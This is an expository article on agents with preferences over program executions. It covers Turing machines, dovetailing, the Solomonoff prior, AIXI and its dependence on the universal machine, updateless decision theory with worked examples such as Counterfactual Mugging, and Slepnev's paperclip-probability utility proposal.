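# Preferences over programs and other agents in environments that run every program

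## Programs, universal machines and agents that predict them

In decision theory, an agent chooses among acts based on its beliefs and preferences. Its preferences usually concern what it will receive or what will happen around it. Some formal models also let an agent have preferences about how computer programs run, including programs that do not contain the agent. These models treat the world as a list of programs, or as one machine that runs every program, and take their basic concepts from the theory of computation.

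A short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and checks whether each is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it prints "found" and stops. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program prints only if the conjecture is false. The program takes no input and does not contain the agent's code. Suppose an agent wants this program to print "found". Can the agent have this preference, and can it act on it?

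It seems easy for an agent to have a preference about what a program does. For example, a rule that gives the value 1 to a run that prints "found" and 0 to any other run is definite, whether or not anyone can work out which run occurs. But the agent seems unable to act on this preference, because the program's code fixes every step and the program takes no input through which the agent could influence it. Whether these two claims are correct depends on what a program is, what an agent can know about one, and how the agent's choice rule handles programs.

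### Programs and the machine that runs them

The standard model of a computer here is the Turing machine, a device with a finite set of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, writes the machine's program as a finite list of rules, each with five parts: the current state, the symbol read, the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square left or right), and the next state. One example program has four rules, two of which never apply, and writes alternating 0s and 1s on the tape forever. The model sets no limit on tape or time, so no problem is uncomputable in this sense because of a shortage of memory.

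A machine's complete configuration consists of the contents of the tape, the position of the reading head and the internal state, which together determine what happens next. A program's execution history is the list of every configuration it passes through. An agent that has preferences about how a program runs has preferences about this history.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, showed that one fixed machine can simulate any other. He encoded the rules of each machine as a string of letters, and the letters as digits, so that every machine has a number. The universal machine starts with one of these strings of letters on its tape and writes out the successive configurations of the machine it describes further along the tape. To produce each configuration, it finds the rule that applies to the latest one and copies out the result. To make the universal machine compute something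 else, one changes the string. From here on, a program is a string of bits that serves as input to some universal machine U.

### What no program can find out about all programs

The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. No such method exists. If a program H could do this, one could write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own code as input. D then loops forever if H determines that p stops, and stops if H determines that p doesn't. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H determined it would do. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

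The Goldbach case needs a closely related result, which Turing proved directly. No machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. Turing called a machine circle-free if it goes on printing figures forever, and he assumed that there was a test for this. This test could be used to build a machine that goes through all the machine numbers in order and, when it reaches the n-th circle-free machine, writes down that machine's n-th figure. The new machine is also circle-free, so it must eventually reach its own number. Its instructions then require it to compute its next figure in order to find that same figure, so it gets stuck, which contradicts its being circle-free. Turing then showed that a test for printing would yield a test for circle-freeness, so there is no test for printing either.

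These results rule out a single method that works for every program, but someone could still settle a particular program by a proof, as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle this one. If the program prints "found", running it for long enough will show that, but no amount of running will show that it never prints. So an agent can have a definite preference about a program and never learn whether the program satisfies it.

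### Running every program by turns

A universal machine can run any program, and it can run all of them by dovetailing, which means taking turns. At stage n, the machine adds program n to those already under way and runs one more step of each. Running the programs one after another would not work, because program 1 might never stop and program 2 would then never start. The endless programs can't be excluded beforehand either, because the halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can identify all of them.

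| Stage | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | program 1, step 1 |
| 2 | program 1, step 2; program 2, step 1 |
| 3 | program 1, step 3; program 2, step 2; program 3, step 1 |
| 4 | program 1, step 4; program 2, step 3; program 3, step 2; program 4, step 1 |

Step t of program k comes at stage k + t − 1. For example, the thousandth step of program 100 comes at stage 1,099 and is step number 603,451 of the whole schedule. The schedule is slow, but it reaches every step of every program after finitely many steps. The list includes the Goldbach program and any programs that contain the agent.

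### The Solomonoff prior

Dovetailing runs every program without ranking them. A reasoner who wants to predict needs a ranking, because for any finite stretch of data there are infinitely many programs that reproduce it and then go on differently. Ray Solomonoff proposed to weight them by length. In the form given by Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the prior of a string x is the probability that the output of U begins with x when fair coin flips supply the input:

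$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs p (those without idle bits at the end) whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The chance that ℓ(p) coin flips produce p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. If the shorter program predicts 0 next and the longer one predicts 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability 4/5. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one keeps all the remaining weight. The predictor learns only by eliminating programs that the data contradict in this way.

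No program can compute ξ(x) exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print x. A dovetailer can approach the value from below by adding each program's weight to the total once its output begins with x. A theorem by Solomonoff, which Hutter restates, supports using this prior. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions of ξ converge to the true probabilities, and the expected squared errors have a finite sum over all time. The bound on that sum grows with the length of the shortest program for the distribution.

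These weights depend on the universal machine U, and the theory gives no reason to prefer U to another. On another universal machine V, the counterpart of the 3-bit program may take 6 bits and the counterpart of the 5-bit program only 4. Their weights are then 1/64 and 1/16, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the second program. The difference between machines is limited because V can run any program for U with a translator. If the translator takes c bits, no program needs more than c extra bits on V. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine therefore changes the bound on wrong predictions for a computable sequence only by a constant. This constant matters little to a predictor with plenty of data, but it can completely determine the predictions when there is little data, and a perverse choice of V can make it arbitrarily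 large.

### From prediction to choice

Expected utility connects predictions with acts. Each act a can lead to various outcomes o, each outcome has a utility u(o), and the agent takes the act with the highest average utility, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

Suppose the outcome includes what the Goldbach program does, and the agent's utility is 1 if the program prints "found", plus whatever else it values. If the agent assigns the same probability to the program printing "found" whichever act it assumes, this preference adds the same amount to every act's expected utility and does not affect the agent's choice. It would affect the choice only if assuming different acts led the agent to different conclusions about the program. This relation between two computations is called logical dependence, and it does not obviously require either computation to contain the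 other.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that naive applications of decision theory use probabilities and utilities to rank acts, while justifications of the framework generally start from the agent's preferences among acts. Starting from those preferences would be awkward here, because if none of the available acts bears on the Goldbach program, an agent that cares about it and an agent that does not may rank all their acts alike. To tell the two agents apart, one has to take the utility function as given, as the models of agents with preferences about programs do.

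### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI puts expected utility and the Solomonoff prior together. It is an ideal agent for an unknown environment, on the sole assumption that some computable probability distribution generates the environment. Agent and environment interact in cycles: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, the agent works like an idealised scientist, starting with all possible environments and narrowing them down to those that fit its history. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for choosing an action in one line:

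$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- k is the present cycle and m the last cycle that counts.
- a, o and r, with a cycle number, are the action, observation and reward of that cycle. For cycles before k they are the ones that actually occurred.
- q is a program for an environment, and ℓ(q) its length in bits.
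- U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what the universal machine returns when it runs q and feeds it those actions.
- "max" picks the highest value over the possible actions, and "arg max" picks the action that attains it.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible percepts of one cycle. The Σ over q adds up the weights of the environments that would return exactly this sequence of percepts.

The line is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, the rule takes the total weight of the environment programs that agree with the past and would produce that future, and multiplies it by the rewards in that future. It then works back from cycle m to cycle k, adding over percepts, because the agent does not control them, and taking the maximum over later actions, because the agent will choose each one after seeing the percepts before it. The rule doesn't divide by the total weight of the programs that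 agree with the past, because dividing every score by the same number would not change the ranking.

The two programs from before can serve as environments with one cycle left. Let the 3-bit environment give a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B, and let the 5-bit environment give 3 for B and 0 for A. Then A scores 1/8, or 4/32, and B scores 3/32, so AIXI takes A. On the machine V, where the lengths are 6 and 4 bits, A scores 1/64 and B scores 12/64, so AIXI takes B.

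Hutter thought such effects unimportant. He wrote that the model depends only "slightly" on the universal machine, and he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program would solve or learn tasks significantly faster. In a later paper, Leike and Hutter retract much of this. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that puts heavy weight on an environment that returns normal percepts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards. A second construction, for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, uses a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way before the environment receives them. The scramblings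 cancel out, so all behaviour is equally good. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits.

Prediction does not have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent sees only what follows the actions it takes, and a bad prior can keep it from taking the actions that would correct that prior. The choice of U is therefore a real parameter of AIXI, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory.

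### An agent outside the programs it weighs

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. One tape carries actions from agent to environment, another carries percepts back, and each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Every program q in the action rule takes actions as input and returns percepts, and the agent's own computation is not part of q. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this sort "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through set channels. The environments that AIXI weighs also cannot include AIXI itself, or another agent like it, because they are computable and AIXI is not.

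AIXI's action rule cannot represent a preference for the Goldbach program to print "found". AIXI maximises the sum of the rewards that arrive on its input tape, and the Goldbach program sends it none. Some environment q may well contain the Goldbach program as a subroutine and give a reward when it prints. AIXI would then value the printing as a source of reward, but it would value anything else that produced the same reward just as much. An agent that wants the program to print "found" for its own sake needs a utility function whose argument is the program's run rather than a reward signal.

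## Preferences defined on how programs run

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published on the forum LessWrong, proposed an agent whose utility function takes the runs of programs as its argument. LessWrong members later called the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent can want the Goldbach program to print "found" for its own sake if that program is on the list of programs it cares about and it gives more utility to runs that print it.

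### The algorithm, the list and the intuition

Dai starts from the perspective of an agent's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives a bit string X, containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. To choose its output, S must compare the consequences of returning Y on input X with those of returning some other string Z.

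The choice of S's output most directly affects programs that call S as a subroutine. A program that runs S on X gets Y back, and its later steps may depend on that result. Anyone who knows enough about the program can work out how the rest of its run would differ if S returned Z instead. The choice can also affect programs that call a subroutine logically equivalent to S. An agent with preferences about how these programs run can therefore act on those preferences by choosing its output. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that calls S, so he needs no separate account of physical consequences.

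The agent may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives it a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. Its utility function U assigns a number to each whole vector ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where Eᵢ is an execution history of Pᵢ. The agent also can't know for certain how the programs would run, since it doesn't know every logical consequence of their code. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that gives the probabilities of the vectors under each output the agent could produce.

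McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting rule, now known as UDT1, as follows:

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here 𝓔 is the set of all vectors of histories that might occur, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X,Y,E) is the probability that every program on the list has the history that E assigns to it if S returns Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y these probabilities sum to 1. S returns the output with the highest expected utility. (With infinitely many programs the sum may have to become an integral. If each program could run in two ways, independently and with equal probability, every single vector would have probability 0.)

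UDT1 is "updateless" in the sense that receiving an input X doesn't lower the weight of any program on the list. X enters the formula only through the supposition that S returns Y on X. In AIXI, by contrast, observations eliminate environments.

### Counterfactual Mugging

Vladimir Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging problem shows the difference this makes. Omega, a being that predicts the agent's behaviour, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

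Dai writes this as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. The agent's balance starts at $100. In the heads run, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, it calls a prediction routine, which estimates what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the estimate is "give $100". The agent's utility is its balance, and each run has a weight of one half. With an accurate predictor the figures are these:

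| Output on "heads" | Balance in the heads run | Balance in the tails run | Expected balance over both runs | Expected balance if only the heads run counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 | $0 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100 | $100 |

Suppose the coin lands heads and S receives the input "heads". An agent that updates on this input gives the tails run probability 0, compares the two figures in the last column and refuses to pay. Dai's agent pays because it still compares $5,050 with $100. The tails run remains on its list, and the prediction in that run still depends on what S returns on "heads". *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), where Omega asks for the money on tails instead, gives the same reason: the decision affects both runs, the runs have equal weight, and the result of the toss changes neither fact.

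Paying can be better even if the predictor is only slightly accurate. Paying costs $100 in a run with weight one half, so it lowers the expected balance by $50. If paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d, it also adds 0.5 × $10,000 × d to the expected balance. Paying is therefore better whenever d is more than 0.01, or one percentage point.

Dai gives an example in which an agent that never updates behaves exactly like one that does. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that then appears. The agent cares equally about all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out.

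Suppose the first ball is red. S receives the input "red" in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is also red in 806,400 of these. The answer that maximises the average score is therefore 4/9, which is also what Bayesian updating gives. The orders that begin with white still count toward the average, but S's answer to "red" has no effect on them, so they add the same amount to the score of every answer. In Counterfactual Mugging, by contrast, the predictor makes the answer to "heads" affect a run where the coin never lands heads.

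People disagree about whether the agent should pay. A commenter on an earlier post by Dai, *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), argued for keeping the $100 because the game is over and giving up money now can't earn any in another branch. Paying indeed doesn't increase the balance in the heads run, but Dai's agent also values the tails run for its own sake, since the balance there has the same weight in its utility function before and after the toss. Refusing would be correct if the agent's utility function covered only the heads run once it had seen heads. The dispute is therefore about whether an observation should change which runs an agent values, and the formula assumes that it should not.

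One argument for this assumption concerns commitments. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how well the agent can expect to do given that it performs them. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, agents of both kinds refuse to pay after heads. Yet the causal agent would have agreed to pay if asked before Omega examined it to make the prediction, and the evidential agent would have agreed if asked before it learned the result of the toss. Both therefore have a reason to bind themselves in advance or rewrite their own code, while an agent with UDT has no such reason here.

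Dai had tried to reconstruct Timeless Decision Theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published, but UDT gives a different answer in this case. According to LessWrong, an agent using Timeless Decision Theory does what it would have committed itself to given everything it has observed so far, so it refuses. Under UDT, the agent evaluates commitments without taking those observations into account.

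The argument from commitments is good advice for a builder who writes S before the toss and will collect the winnings. It is weaker for an agent that already knows the coin landed heads, since that agent could accept that it would once have wanted to commit itself and still not care about the tails run. One can also accept the formula without assuming the agent cares about the tails run. On this reading, the agent regards the tails run as something that did not happen, and the weighted sum defines which act is right. Both readings give the same outputs.

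### Choosing a whole policy

UDT1 selects an output for one input at a time. Dai later found a case where this makes an agent fail to coordinate with itself. Omega copies the agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 runs S on the input 1 and has to estimate what S returns on the input 2. If its mathematical intuition is that "S returns A on 1" implies "S returns A on 2", then by symmetry B on 1 implies B on 2, and both choices appear to earn nothing. If its intuition is instead that A on 1 implies B on 2, then by symmetry B on 1 implies A on 2, and both choices appear to earn $10. Either way, S is indifferent and might as well return A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, so neither copy gets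 any money.

Dai's revised rule, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and ranks complete mappings from inputs to outputs, which are also called policies. In McAllister's notation, I is the set of mappings f that the algorithm might be implementing:

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

M(f,E) is now the probability of the vector E if S implements the whole mapping f. S finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X), where X is the input it received. The ranking of mappings does not depend on X, so S needs to compute it only once.

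The example has four mappings. Two give both copies the same letter and earn nothing, and the other two give the copies different letters and earn $10 each. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie between the two good mappings the same way. If both select "A on 1, B on 2", copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both get paid.

UDT1 can also handle this case if its intuition has the solution built in. Suppose the intuition predicts B on input 2 whenever S considers input 1, and A on input 1 whenever S considers input 2. Copy 1 then calculates that A earns $10 and B earns nothing, and copy 2 calculates the reverse. But whoever wrote the intuition had to solve the coordination problem first, whereas UDT1.1 finds the solution by ranking the mappings.

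The failure can occur even when there is no symmetry to break. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent assigns probability q to choosing $20 in the other case, regardless of its choice in this one. Then the expected value is 20q dollars for choosing $20 and 10(1 − q) dollars for choosing $10, so the agent chooses $10 whenever q is below one third. UDT1.1 compares the policies of always taking $20 and always taking $10, so it always takes $20.

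In Dai's program for Counterfactual Mugging, only the output on "heads" matters, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree on that problem. The repair is straightforward when every copy has the same code and the same utility function. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical correlations does not let a single agent coordinate with itself, it probably won't be enough to produce a good and fair outcome among agents with different code and different utility functions.

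### Adding up programs, and multiplying them

The utility function in Counterfactual Mugging is an average of the two balances. Dai allows this form whenever the agent's preferences about one program are independent of what happens in the others. Its utility function is then additive:

$$U(\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i)$$

Each program Pᵢ has a weight wᵢ and a function uᵢ that assigns a utility to each of its histories. But the utility function in UDT takes the whole vector of histories as input, so it need not be built from separate weights and utilities for each program.

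Suppose the agent gets c₁ pieces of chocolate in P₁ and c₂ pieces in P₂. If it cares about the sum c₁ + c₂, its preferences are additive with equal weights, and it behaves like an ordinary agent that likes chocolate and thinks P₁ and P₂ are equally likely to be the real world. If it cares about the product c₁ × c₂, an extra piece in P₁ adds c₂ to its utility, so that piece is worth nothing if there is no chocolate in P₂ and three units if there are three pieces there. An ordinary expected utility calculation assigns a utility to the outcome in each world separately and averages these utilities with fixed probabilities. This doesn't work for the product, because the outcome in P₁ has no separate utility to weight by the probability of P₁.

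Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c₁ + log c₂. For positive amounts, using this sum instead of the product leaves the agent's choices unchanged when it is certain how the programs run, but can change them when it is uncertain. Suppose the agent can have either two pieces in each program for certain, or an even chance of one piece in each or three pieces in each. The certain option has a product of 4 and the gamble has an expected product of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so an agent that cares about the product takes the gamble. The expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain option, at about 1.39 against 1.10 for the gamble.

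Even additive weights can be read as probabilities but don't have to be. Doubling a program's weight and halving its utilities changes neither U nor any choice. The weights of different programs are therefore comparable as probabilities only after someone has decided how utility in one program compares with utility in another. An agent that gives P₁ a large weight might think P₁ is likely to be real or care a lot about what happens in it, and its choices can't distinguish the two. Unlike these weights, the probabilities in M concern how the programs run, and they remain in the formula whatever form U takes.

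Dai had reached this problem in a different way in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, two months before he proposed UDT. The Axiom of Independence requires that an agent prefer A to B if and only if it prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. Dai found this reasonable when p is the probability of a possible world, because only one world is actual and what happens in the others shouldn't matter. He argued that the axiom fails when p expresses the agent's uncertainty about which of several copies it is.

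In Dai's example, an original and a clone wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The goal is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so the best choice is C. But neither vaccine has a value on its own in either room, because its value depends on what the person in the other room gets. Treating the two results as a single outcome restores expected utility, but Dai observes that the probability of being the original then no longer has any role in the decision.

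UDT extends this treatment from copies in one world to different programs. In another example from Dai, an agent chooses among three boxes. The first holds an apple, the second holds an orange, and the third costs a penny and holds whichever fruit a coin toss selected. The toss selects the apple in program P₁ and the orange in program P₂. If the agent values a given fruit equally in both programs and its preferences are additive, the third box is worth a weighted average of the two fruits minus a penny, so it can't beat the better of the first two boxes. An agent that wants one program to contain an apple and the other an orange will pay the penny. Dai concludes that we can't attribute any belief about whether P₁ or P₂ is the real world to this agent. It still maximises expected utility in the sense of the UDT formula, where the outcomes are whole vectors.

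An agent whose preferences are not additive may also have to consider what happens in programs it can't influence. Suppose it chooses whether a lamp in P₂ is red or blue, and P₁ is the Goldbach program. It wants the lamp to be red if the Goldbach program prints "found" and blue if it never does. Its choice has no effect on P₁, but it must still estimate the probability that P₁ prints "found", and it should choose blue if that probability is below one half. Dai suggests that an agent can safely ignore programs that never call S on the present input and are logically independent of its output. This is safe for additive preferences, because such programs add the same amount to every option, but it can lead an agent with preferences like these to the wrong choice.

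### Two missing parts, and Dai's later doubts

Dai did not explain how the mathematical intuition works, and he called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister doesn't even specify how much of the programs' code the intuition can read, since the formalism requires only that it have enough information to supply probabilities. This is a large gap because S is a fixed algorithm that returns one output for each input. For every other output, the intuition has to assign probabilities on the false supposition that S returns it, and anyone who could run S to the end could prove that supposition false. Simulating the programs doesn't help in general, because a program that calls S would make the simulation run S, which would have to simulate the program again.

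One defence of UDT is that its formula separates the rule for choosing from the estimates it uses, so a better account of logical uncertainty could replace M without other changes. Some problems also require very little from M, as the margin of one percentage point in Counterfactual Mugging shows. But as long as M is unspecified, UDT makes definite recommendations only where people already agree on what M should be. Dai described even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as temporary.

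The approach also lacks a way to translate preferences about the physical world into a utility function on execution histories. These histories don't label anything as "chocolate" or "person", and the chocolate example simply assumed a function that reads c₁ off a history. Dai called faithful translation the second major open problem, and the vagueness of human preferences makes it harder. Any agent whose utility function concerns the world itself faces this problem. AIXI avoids it only because it receives its rewards directly on its input tape. Preferences about computations need no translation, because whether the Goldbach program prints "found", for example, is already a fact about its execution history.

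By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought its main result might be to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Some of his doubts concerned the form of the utility function. People seem to have indexical values, meaning they care about what happens to themselves in particular. Two copies of a UDT agent cannot each put themselves first, because they share one utility function on vectors of histories, and if it favours copy 1, both copies favour copy 1. UDT also replaces the question of how to reason about one's location among many copies with the question of how much weight to give each program, and Dai asked where those weights are supposed to come from. He noted too that UDT assumes the agent has access to its own source code, which humans lack.

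Another doubt about UDT concerns mixed populations. Suppose most agents use UDT, a few use causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do. The causal agents defect and end up with more. One reply is that any agent profits when others wrongly believe its choices are correlated with theirs, so the result doesn't count against UDT in particular. Dai answered that the advantage isn't symmetric, since a few UDT agents among many causal ones would gain nothing from being in the minority.

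## One environment that runs every program

The utility function in UDT takes a vector of execution histories, one for each program on the agent's list. If the list contains every program, a single history can carry the same information. Let D be the program that dovetails all the others, adding one new program at each stage. Step t of program k is then step number

$$\frac{(k+t-1)(k+t-2)}{2}+k$$

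in D's run. Anyone who has D's history can use this formula to pick out the steps of program k and put them back in order. (If program k stops, D lets its later turns pass idle.) Doing this for every k recovers the whole vector, so the agent can have a utility function on D's history that agrees with the old one:

$$U_D(E_D)=U(\langle r_1(E_D),r_2(E_D),\ldots\rangle)$$

Here E_D is the history of D, and r_k extracts the run of program k from it. If the Goldbach program is number g on the list, an agent that wants the program to print "found" has a preference about r_g(E_D).

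### What the single program adds

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, described such a world twelve years before Dai proposed UDT. He imagined a "Great Programmer" whose computer dovetails every computable universe, including ours. His schedule gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. The thousandth step of program 100 then comes at about step 1.3 × 10³³, compared with step 603,451 under D's schedule. The inhabitants of a universe can't notice these delays, because they don't know how many steps the computer takes between consecutive steps of their own program.

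The schedule doesn't change the value of a utility function defined over the separate runs, since both schedules contain the same runs. If the utility function instead counted good events per step of the computer, the agent's priorities would depend on the schedule, because program 1 takes up half of all steps in Schmidhuber's schedule and a share that shrinks towards zero in D's.

Schmidhuber prefers one program that runs every universe because it is very short, whereas the programs for most individual universes are long. He writes universes as strings over three symbols, and fewer than one string in 59,049 has a program more than ten symbols shorter than the string itself. Running every universe therefore usually takes much less code than running only one arbitrarily chosen universe.

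Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, objects that this saving is an illusion for anyone who wants to predict. If our universe is computable, D's run contains it, but we can't use D to predict anything until we know which part of the run is ours, which amounts to knowing the program for our universe. As an extreme case, he gives the string 1 10 11 100 101…, which lists the binary numbers in order. It contains every finite string, including any finite description of our world, but stating where that description begins takes as much information as the description itself.

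An agent that chooses by the effects on all programs doesn't have to know which part of D's run is its own. But it needs weights to compare effects in different programs. D's history contains no weights, so the agent's utility function has to supply them, and the usual choice is the Solomonoff prior. Equal positive weights would have an infinite sum, because there are infinitely many programs. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber (2000) contrasts his approach on this point with that of the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave all mathematical structures equal statistical weight.

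D is a program, so it also occurs on its own list, and Schmidhuber notes that this produces infinite chains of Great Programmers. The Goldbach program therefore runs infinitely many times in D's history. This repetition need not change an agent's choices. Suppose D has weight d and the agent gives a run of program k inside D the weight d × wₖ. The runs of program k at all levels of nesting then have a total weight of wₖ + d·wₖ + d²·wₖ + …, or wₖ/(1 − d), so every program's weight goes up by the same factor.

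### Every program runs, or one does

An environment that gives every program a weight has two interpretations. Either every program runs and the weights are part of the agent's utility function, or only one program runs, the agent doesn't know which, and the weights are probabilities.

With additive preferences, an act is worth the sum of wᵢuᵢ(Eᵢ) if every program runs. If only one program runs, and pᵢ is the probability that it is program i, the act's expected utility is the sum of pᵢuᵢ(Eᵢ). The two sums are equal when the weights equal the probabilities, so the agent makes the same choices in both cases. For example, if two programs have equal weight, the agent makes the same choices whether it adds their utilities or averages them.

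The readings can give different results when preferences are not additive, as with the agent that multiplied its pieces of chocolate. Suppose two equally weighted programs, P₁ and P₂, each contain one copy of a song, and no other copies exist. Act X keeps the copy in P₁ and loses the one in P₂. Act Y keeps both copies if a certain uncalculated digit of π is even, and loses both if it is odd.

| What the agent values | Which programs run | Act X | Act Y |
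|---|---|---|---|
| The weighted number of copies kept | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The weighted number of copies kept | One, unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| That at least one copy exists somewhere | Both | 1 | 1/2 |
| That at least one copy exists somewhere | One, unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent that only wants the song to exist somewhere prefers X to Y if both programs run. If only one runs, "somewhere" means in that program, and X is no better than Y.

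Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the average amount of some good across the programs that run. It can have one unit in each program, or three units in P₁ and none in P₂. If both programs run, the options are worth √1 = 1 and √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so it takes the three units. If only one program runs, with equal probability for each, the expected utilities are 1 and √3/2 ≈ 0.87, so it takes one unit in each. In the discussion below Benya (2014), *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Scott Garrabrant said that he would care about universes differently if a random draw had made only one of them exist, and he attributed the difference to risk aversion.

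Observation cannot show which reading is right, because a program runs the same way whether or not other programs run too. An agent with additive preferences can ignore the question, but for any other agent, the choice of reading is part of its values or its metaphysics.

### Raising the probability of a bit string

On either reading, the agent needs to assign a utility to every program's run, including programs nobody has inspected. Dai left open how to find people or chocolate in a program's execution history.

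Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, suggested avoiding this by valuing the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical object that depends on all programs at once. The prior gives each finite bit string x a probability P(x). One can tell a UDT agent to maximize P(A), where A is a string that describes the shape of a paperclip.

The agent can compare the values P(A) would have if the agent returned different outputs, even though no act can change P's definition. This is possible because the agent does not know all of P's values, and P depends on what every program does, including programs that contain the agent.

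An example with made-up lengths shows how that would lead to paperclips. A program can output A by simulating our physics, going to a certain place and reading off the pattern there. Suppose the physics takes 500 bits, and the address and reading instructions take another 100. If the pattern is there, this program contributes 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ to P(A). If the agent puts the pattern in 1,024 places with addresses of the same length, the programs that read them contribute 2⁻⁵⁹⁰ in total. Slepnev expected that an agent able to act would cover our world until it "looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible". He called the idea scary because well-meaning people might use it with a description of a happy brain and still lose many human values.

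Slepnev's method also allows goals that are not additive. The agent could aim for a balance between paperclips and staples by minimising |P(A) − P(B)|, where B describes a staple. No assignment of utilities to single programs gives this goal. Consider two programs of weight w that each output either A or B. The difference is 0 if their outputs differ and 2w if they match. If each program contributed separately, "both A" and "both B" would have the same total score as the two mixed cases, because each pair of cases contains the same four runs, but the totals are 4w and 0.

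Some programs print A or B directly, without simulating any world. An agent with the paperclip goal can ignore them, because it only maximises P(A) and their contribution is the same whatever it does, but they matter to an agent with the balance goal. Suppose the shortest such program for A has 310 bits and the shortest for B has 311. These two programs alone put P(A) ahead by 2⁻³¹¹, vastly more than the 2⁻⁵⁹⁰ that the agent can contribute. Unless other programs happen to close the gap, the agent should make only staples, forever. It would aim for a real mixture only if A and B were so complex that simulating a world and finding them there took less code than printing them.

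A commenter on the post doubted that this happens often, because the bits in a computer's memory look nothing like the quantum state of the matter that stores them. Finding and reading those bits, the commenter argued, might take more data than specifying both the universe and the contents of the memory. Another commenter replied that a relatively short program could turn one description into the other. Neither gave an estimate, and the answer determines how much of P(A) depends on anything that happens in a world.

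### Gliders in every universe

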